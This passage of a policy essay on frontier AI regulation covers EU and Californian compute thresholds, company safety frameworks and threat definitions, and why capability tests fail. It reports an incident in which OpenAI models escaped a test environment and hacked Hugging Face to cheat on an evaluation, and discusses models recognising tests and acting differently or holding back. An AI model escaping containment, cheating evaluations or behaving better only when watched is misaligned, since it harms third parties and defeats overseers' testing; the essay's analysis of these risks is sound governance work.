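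Under Annex XIII, a model counts as having a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The payments model from the previous section, with 8,000 customers, would fall short, though the Commission could still weigh the other criteria. Customer numbers do not become saturated as benchmarks do, but they do not help identify a model that one attacker uses to make a weapon.

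Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators want to know, and they can catch a distilled model that took little compute to train. But they require at least a partly trained model. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after it is on the market. A developer that wants to avoid extra duties also has a reason to use weak elicitation, so that its model scores badly.

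*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds the objection that tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. It argues that governments should be able to halt large training runs, with compute as the preferred trigger. Regulators would use broad capability tests to keep the compute threshold up to date. If a level of performance that used to take 10^25 FLOP now takes 4 × 10^24, they would lower the threshold to match, with a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

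This is a good use of tests because it preserves the early notice that compute gives. It works only if the tests can still compare models from different years and regulators are willing to cover more models each time they lower the threshold. A capability index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, might compare models better than any single test and might eventually replace compute as the basis for the threshold.

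### Lines around companies

SB 53 sets one threshold for models and another for companies. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. Only developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must publish a full safety framework.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for making the company the main object of regulation, with spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A company's security and management usually outlast any one of its models. A company also can't escape such a rule by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

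Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to look at whole organisations, because a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. In a July 2026 incident that OpenAI confirmed, for example, two of its models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but a rule about how a company runs its tests would apply whether or not a model was on sale.

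Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells nothing would escape California's heavier duties even if it had the world's most capable model. A spending test would cover that laboratory, but it could also cover a carmaker that spends the same amount on driving software, unless the rule applied only to companies with a frontier model. Dollar thresholds do go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds. Inflation changes the value of a dollar threshold by a few percent in a normal year, while the capability achievable with a given amount of compute changes several-fold.

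Neither company test covers a small firm whose cheap model can do what only frontier models could do two years earlier. To cover such a firm, regulators need a threshold based on dangerous capabilities. A sensible law would probably combine this with a compute threshold for early notice and a spending test for company-wide duties, such as protecting models from theft. France and Germany could then get relief for small firms without a higher compute threshold, although a small firm with a dangerous model would still have to manage that danger.

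### The EU threshold after the 2026 amendments

The 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the law, to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not change Article 51, which still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, on the European Commission's website.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a full new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. By April 2026 it had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi, even though experts and EU governments had urged it to, and it appears to have announced no change since. Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because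 they let dangerous models stay below it, but more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper and lets more companies cross it, which is a reason to raise it if regulators can't oversee them all.

According to DLA Piper's account of the guidelines, a provider that wants to rebut the presumption must rely on the model's capabilities, and showing that safeguards reduce the risk is not enough. The model with near-perfect guardrails that Hacker and colleagues describe would therefore keep its classification. The Commission has wide discretion to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

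The provider of an ageing model can argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models. GPT-4, for example, was trained with about twice the threshold amount of compute but is now years behind the frontier. If the Commission accepts this argument, models will drop out of coverage when newer ones overtake them, even if they are as dangerous as before. If it rejects the argument, the list of covered models will keep growing with ones that hardly anyone worries about. The Commission could avoid both results by asking whether the old model still has a specific dangerous capability, though the wording of Article 3(64) offers little support for that test.

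The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. A modification is generally presumed to create a new model, with duties for the company that made it, if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of extra training. DLA Piper is sceptical of this rule because it has seen institutions materially change a model's capabilities with far less compute. For example, a company could fine-tune a general model on laboratory protocols and stay well below the threshold.

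### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

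The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, most of them companies not yet in informal contact with the office. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

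In September, after reports of further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The EU's cybersecurity agency was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Its publicly known enforcement had still consisted mainly of questions, tests and warnings. An open letter to EU leaders that month urged the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

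The Commission has few people for this work. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff just before enforcement began. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, about 32 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026, or roughly one for each member of the unit. With the same staff in 2028, each person would have to handle a new model every nine months, on top of the older ones. Some of these models will never be sold in the EU, which reduces the workload. The AI Office is recruiting (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*) and can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

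More staff will not help much if the Commission cannot check what companies tell it. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. The open letter notes that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results. Without that capacity, a company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays just below the presumption threshold, even if the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25. An outside estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of two can't show which figure is right, so the Commission would need the company's training records.

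## Writing threat definitions that can be revised

A company that falls under these laws must still decide which dangers to test its models for. It describes these dangers in threat definitions, which companies often rewrite. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. Some revision is unavoidable as models and evidence change, so a good definition should make it easy to see what each revision changed.

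### The parts of a threat definition

A usable definition has six parts: the actor, the target, the means of attack, the amount of uplift, the baseline for measuring it, and the severity of the harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds of eight companies, most of which leave out some of these parts.

Amazon specifies an actor with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The Emirati technology company G42 specifies no actor, and its wording covers "unsecured or secured targets", which includes every computer. Microsoft counts "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is more exact. One of its criteria is a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. If that costs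 $2 million today, a model that cuts the cost to $200,000 meets the criterion.

Severity thresholds vary just as much. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A chemical attack that kills 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but not meet OpenAI's definition.

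### Rewriting a vague threshold

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold leaves much unspecified. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) says the baseline is a world without generative AI. The right-hand column below fills in the unspecified parts with invented numbers.

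| Part | Google DeepMind's wording | A version that evaluators could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Not stated | A gang of five with experience of ordinary ransomware attacks, $100,000 and three months |
| Target | Not stated | A chain of 20 hospitals that installs security updates within 30 days |
| Means | "High impact cyber attacks" | Breaking into the shared network and encrypting patient records |
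| Uplift | "Sufficient" | At least doubles the gang's chance of success, and raises it by at least five percentage points |
| Baseline | Without generative AI | The same gang with the tools available in 2021 |
| Severity | "Severe scale" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

The uplift must meet both conditions because doubling a chance of one in 100,000 hardly matters. No model can double a chance that is already above 50%, but a gang with that chance of success barely needs the model.

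An advantage of these numbers is that people can dispute any of them. If the company later changes the gang of five to a team of 50, readers can see that it changed only the actor. With the original sentence, the company could reinterpret the actor in the same way without changing the wording.

Evaluators could test most of this definition by giving 40 teams a simulated hospital network and letting half of them use the model. They can't test the severity, so they have to estimate it. If two of the 20 teams without the model succeed and five of the 20 with it do, both uplift conditions hold. But chance alone could easily produce such a gap, so the definition should also specify how much certainty it requires.

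### Capability wording and outcome wording

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm is expected, whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what the model can do. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that automates entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or that automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without yet meeting Google DeepMind's.

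The two kinds of wording also give different results when defences improve. If most hospitals that run a flawed program install the fix, a model that can exploit the flaw still meets a capability threshold, but it could drop below an outcome threshold because the expected harm has fallen.

Outcome wording is closer to what society cares about, but it requires an estimate of harm, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate low. Capability wording is easier to test before release, and a company can't get around it by predicting that hospitals will patch in time. Its meaning still shifts, because a "hardened" target becomes more difficult to attack as defenders improve.

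Meta defines threats by both outcome and capability. It starts with an outcome, such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network, then describes a scenario that would produce it and the capabilities that the scenario requires. This seems the best approach, because the capability can serve as the trigger while the outcome is the reason for choosing it. If hospitals become harder to attack, the company can revise the link between capability and outcome and explain why.

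### What companies have changed

As of December 2026, Anthropic is using version 3.4 of its policy, from July. OpenAI still appears to be using version 2 of its framework, from April 2025. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework that Anterola and colleagues quoted in July 2026 was 3.0, from September 2025.

They differ most on cybersecurity. In version 2.2, Anthropic described a worrying level of cyber capability but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without settling either question, and did not restore it in version 3.4. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests for cyber capability, but its policy does not commit it to applying safeguards in response to the results. Anthropic does set out levels of cyber risk in a separate compliance document, as Jackson and colleagues mention,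 so reading only the main policy would be misleading.

In biology, Anthropic kept the threat category but changed its wording. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covers a model that could let a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. It applies only to weapons that could cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

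This definition is fairly complete, since it specifies an actor, a means, an amount of uplift and a severity. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.2, a month earlier, had changed only external review and the powers of the company's trustees.

Version 3.0 also changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had earlier committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The company still promises to delay in narrower cases, such as when it has a clear lead in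 developing a highly capable model.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revision added five criteria for the dangers OpenAI tracks most closely. Each must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also split its old model autonomy category, keeping self-improvement among the tracked dangers and moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to a research list. It removed persuasion, for which the 2023 version had set a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the new criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this explanation unconvincing, though he accepted that part of the answer to persuasion must come from society.

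By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, which it linked to its own research on the subject.

The EU's code of practice limits which risks signatories can drop. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets EU and Californian rules, has risk tiers for all four. This brought manipulation back into OpenAI's risk frameworks 13 months after the company had removed it. But OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that framework still has no threshold for manipulation.

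| Risk named in the EU code | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological; the rest on the research list | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Self-improvement; other autonomy on the research list | Yes |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | High and Critical | One level |
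| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold since 2025 | Yes, since 2025 |

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack when given only a broad goal. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

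Between those dates, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework because of the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. The existing framework concentrates on what a model can do and which safeguards it then needs. OpenAI now wants it to cover how the company monitors, aligns and contains models throughout training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped and so was not running monitoring on it.

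According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was in late September still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Uplift depends on what the attacker could have done without the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a novice who has the model with a fixed baseline, a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a different fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Any help GPT-4 gave is therefore part of Anthropic's baseline but counts as uplift under OpenAI's.

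Amazon compares its model with other publicly available research and tools, which improve every month. Several of Meta's scenarios require an attack to cost significantly less than the same service on the black market. If AI halves black-market prices, an attack must cost significantly less than the new price to qualify.

The choice matters most when progress comes in small steps. Suppose the ransomware gang has a 2% chance of success with 2021 tools. Ten models then come out in turn, each raising the chance by a fifth over the model before it. The definition above counts uplift that at least doubles the chance and adds at least five percentage points.

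| Release | Chance of success | Compared with the previous release | Compared with 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.2 times, +0.4 points | 1.2 times, +0.4 points |
| 4 | 4.1% | 1.2 times, +0.7 points | 2.1 times, +2.1 points |
| 7 | 7.2% | 1.2 times, +1.2 points | 3.6 times, +5.2 points |
| 10 | 12.4% | 1.2 times, +2.1 points | 6.2 times, +10.4 points |

No release comes close to the threshold when measured against the moving baseline, but the seventh crosses it when measured against the fixed one. By the tenth release, the gang is about six times as likely to succeed as it was in 2021. If five companies had each made two of these releases, each could truthfully report that neither of its models had made much difference.

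The moving baseline does show how much withholding a new model would reduce the risk, which a company needs to know. If nine models are already available to the gang, withholding the tenth lowers its chance only from 12.4% to 10.3%. A fixed baseline can't show this, and it would also flag an eleventh model that was no better than the seventh, even though withholding that model wouldn't lower the gang's chance at all.

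But a moving baseline should include only what the actor can get. If the company behind the ninth model offers it only to vetted hospitals and security firms, the gang still has the eighth. The tenth release then raises the gang's chance from 8.6% to 12.4%, nearly twice the increase the company would have reported.

Fixed baselines become harder to use as they age. To measure uplift over 2021, evaluators need a comparison group that works without modern tools, but its members may have spent years learning from AI. Companies also retire old models, so the best models of 2023 may not be available for a test in 2028. Evaluators could partly solve this by recording how teams perform with today's tools and keeping the tasks for later comparison.

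Companies should report both figures. They can use the change since the previous release to decide whether withholding a model would help, and governments can use the change since 2021 to judge how much more protection hospitals need.

Anthropic's policy partly does this. Its risk reports must discuss the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and must acknowledge significant absolute risk even if the company's own contribution is small. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about that smaller contribution, the company's board and trustees must approve the report. OpenAI also allows such arguments. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2 of the framework, said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

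### Learning from evidence or loosening under competition

Companies say they revise definitions because they learn, and some changes fit this explanation well. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating early signs that a model could replicate itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, explaining that it had set the threshold before it understood the threat. In the same version, it added a threshold for AI research, which it revised again in July 2026, admitting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident include extra monitoring, which the company estimates takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. A company that only wanted looser rules would be unlikely to add such monitoring voluntarily.

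Other changes look more like loosening. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. It said the threats in question didn't depend much on a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change only eight days before it first applied the standard to a model.

The timing of OpenAI's rewrite is also awkward, because the company announced it 11 days after failing to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had paused many Astra workloads but continued some training under stricter security. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework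 in July. OpenAI disputes the report.

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is easier to classify, because the company gives competition as the reason. One can accept its argument that a lone pause might make the world less safe and still conclude that the commitment became weaker. A company can also learn and loosen its commitments at the same time, since it may learn that keeping a promise would put it at too great a disadvantage.

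Motives are hard to prove, but a good record would make them easier to infer. If a company is learning, the evidence for a change should exist before the change, and some revisions should make thresholds stricter. If it is just loosening them, the changes would come shortly before a model would have crossed the old threshold, and would usually let the model through. Outsiders can already see when thresholds changed, but they usually can't see whether a particular model would have crossed the old one.

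### A record of versions

A company could fix this by keeping a record with numbered versions, a reason for each change, and the result of applying both the old and the new wording to the same model. When giving a reason, the company should state which of the six parts changed and what evidence prompted the change.

Anthropic already does much of this. It maintains a public page that links to earlier versions of its policy and to marked-up copies showing what changed. It explains some changes more fully than others. The changelog for version 3.4 has a paragraph on the threshold for AI research, while the one for version 3.3 has only half a sentence on biological weapons, though Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on that change. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks, but it doesn't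 require them to apply the old wording again.

Applying both wordings would show the effect of a change. Suppose a model meets version 1 of the hospital definition if it at least doubles the gang's chance of success, and version 2 if it at least triples it. The company tests a model that raises the chance from 4% to 10%, a factor of 2.5. The model crosses the threshold under version 1 but not version 2. Readers could see from the record that the revision freed this model from extra safeguards, and judge whether the stated reason was good enough. The company could keep applying the stricter version until an outside reviewer accepted that reason.

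Assessing a model under both the old and new versions of a definition takes little extra work when the same tests cover both. It takes more when a revision changes the actor or the target, because evaluators then have to test different teams or a different network. Companies could limit the double assessment to the first model they judge under each new version, which is also the model they would be most tempted to let through.

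The method fails if the old wording is vague. Nobody can show that a model would have given "sufficient uplift" under last year's definition, because the company can interpret "sufficient" however suits it this year. The definitions in a record therefore need all six parts filled in.

Keeping the definition separate from the tests also helps. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The hospital definition could stay at version 1 while evaluators replaced the simulated network every few months, as long as they recorded which network each model had faced.

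## Checking whether a capability test still works

Even a well-written threat definition leads to wrong conclusions if the test used to apply it no longer works. Evaluators can catch most failures by checking five things: whether the best models all score about the same, whether the questions were in the training data, whether testers allowed a large enough budget, whether models can detect that they are being tested, and whether the test measures the danger or something easier.

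### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score close together but well below the maximum. Scores on a stagnated benchmark may spread out again as models improve.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the measurement error. Write the two scores as fractions, s₁ and s₅, and let m be the square root of the number of questions. Then:

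- error = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / error
- index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than the error. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth-best was 98.2%. The error was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, the gap was 11.4 points and the error was 9.3, so the index was 0.22.

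Using the square root is unusual because it treats 500 questions as if they were about 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated just because of their size. Counting all 500 questions lowers the error on Math-500 to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14. When they checked the effect of counting every question, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

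The index also ignores how high the scores are. If the top five models score between 1% and 3% on a test of 100 questions, the index is 0.90, though a safety evaluator wants a test that every model fails. Anyone using the index has to look at the scores too.

The study covered 60 text benchmarks, most of them from reports that AI developers published between 2022 and 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded the top scores and 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size and authorship. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. That trend alone is not statistically significant, but age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The formula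 itself produces part of the size effect, because more questions mean a smaller error.

Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age, although the age differences between the groups leave some doubt. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to rule out even a fairly large benefit. Still, FrontierMath Tier 4 also became saturated while nearly all its problems were secret. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because benchmarks often become outdated faster than officials can update the lists.

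A time-horizon test that no longer works well instead produces a very wide confidence interval, like METR's for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the estimate is also noisy because METR more often had to guess how long the longest tasks take people instead of measuring it.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran a text-matching check on 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them, including two thirds of the philosophy questions. They also hid a word or an answer option in each question and asked six frontier models to fill the gap, and 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation on this second test. Text matching misses reworded copies, which would explain part of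 the difference, but a good model can also guess some missing words without having seen the question.

Paraphrasing the questions shows more directly how much a score depends on memory. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) reports an MMLU score of 82% with the original wording and 64% with a paraphrase. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a programming test, fell by 8 points. A paraphrase can also make a question harder or less clear, so evaluators should paraphrase some new questions for comparison. If a model loses 3 points on the new questions and 18 on the old ones, about 15 points of its original score probably came from memory.

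### Tools and token budgets

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (word fragments) a model can read and write on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these caps for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They also let models submit several answers and summarise their earlier work when it grew too long.

On FrontierMath, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average, though that average covers only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair that evaluators already run with up to 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points. No single correction factor can therefore convert a score at a low token limit into a score at a high one.

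*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of these researchers work, found a much larger effect on hacking tasks. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about 2 hours with 80% reliability. With a cap of 50 million, that rose to about 14 hours. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. A low cap also understates progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models of the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

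The right token budget for a test depends on the attacker. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), 50 million tokens cost between $400 and $2,000, depending on how many the model reads and how many it writes. The ransomware gang in the previous section has $100,000, so it could afford at least 50 attempts of that size. A test capped at 2.5 million tokens measures only what the gang could do by spending at most $100.

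On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised models' scores by 9.3 points without feedback on whether their answers were right, and by 25.2 points with it. A hacker often gets this feedback from the attack itself, which either works or fails, while someone growing a pathogen gets it slowly, if at all.

If a test score is still rising when a model uses up its token budget, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. In a separate experiment on simulated networks, AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance did not plateau.

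### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

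That shows what models can recognise when asked, but not how often they notice a test unprompted or whether they act on it. Anthropic looked for such effects in Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

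A new model can look safer than an old one simply because it recognises more tests as tests. Suppose an old model recognises 32% of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 3% of tests overall. If a new model recognises 43% but otherwise behaves the same way, it will misbehave in only 2.5% overall. To detect this, evaluators can make the test more realistic, or suppress the model's internal signs of being aware of the test, and see whether its behaviour changes.

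A single score may not be enough to measure a model's evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than it believes.

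### Whether the test measures the danger

A test can pass every check so far and still measure the wrong thing. Lee notes that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real work often depends on other people and on goals that change. METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none useful.

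Models may perform much better on tests than at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but they are a good reason not to use a benchmark horizon to predict what a model will do at work.

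When a test of dangerous capabilities has poor validity, its scores don't predict results in a more realistic trial. For example, if ten models' scores on short hacking puzzles don't predict which of them can get through a simulated hospital network, evaluators should stop using the puzzles as evidence of models' ability to attack hospitals.

### What low and high scores can support

Companies mostly use capability tests to argue that a model can't do something dangerous. A low score supports this argument if the test is no harder than the dangerous task, or covers a step that the task requires. A model that can't break into an undefended, simulated hospital network is unlikely to break into a real one. But a model that scores 3% on unsolved mathematics problems might still be excellent at hacking.

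The test also needs enough tasks. If a model fails all 20 attempts at similar tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

A high score on a demanding, realistic test is evidence of danger, but a high score on a saturated test doesn't show whether a model is dangerous or safe. For example, a model that answers 98% of exam questions about viruses may or may not be able to guide a novice through growing a virus, and the exam has no harder questions to test this.

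The failures described above don't all push a score in the same direction.

| Failure | Symptom | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Top scores are within the error and near the maximum | The test can't rule out danger |
| Contamination | Rewording hurts old questions more than new ones | The model looks more capable than it is |
| Small budget | The score is still rising at the cap | The model looks less capable than it is |
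| Test awareness | Behaviour changes when the situation seems real | The model looks safer, or less capable if it holds back |
| Poor validity | Scores don't predict results in realistic trials | Could go either way |

Contamination usually causes false alarms about dangerous skills, whereas small budgets and a model's awareness that it is being tested can cause false reassurance. An evaluator with only a week before release should therefore check budgets and test awareness before contamination. The order changes for tests of good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, because a model that has memorised the test looks safer than it is.

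### Running out of upper bounds

Ruling out a danger requires a test that the best models still fail, and such tests are becoming scarce. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had maxed out the tests the company had used to rule out a high level of AI research ability in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no.

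Harder tests take a lot of money and time. Lee calculates that paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, assuming it could find someone willing. Paying two programmers for each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, horizons would nearly triple if METR needed six months to prepare the new tasks.

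One way to keep a test usable is to limit how many tokens models can use. AISI says that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on its hacking tasks would be too high to calculate time horizons. The cap helps compare models, but a time horizon measured under it isn't an upper bound for an attacker who can buy more tokens.

Companies now rely more on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It concludes that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. On AI research, it says the model remains well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers, and cites consistent findings from METR's outside testing.

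Experts can consider evidence that no benchmark covers, but outsiders can't repeat their judgements, and a company's staff may have a financial interest in the answer. Trials with people measure uplift more directly but can take months, and Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after publishing the system card for Mythos 5.1.

Outside assessors with access to internal evidence are another substitute. METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which judged how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust only Anthropic.

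### Are there tests left that models fail?

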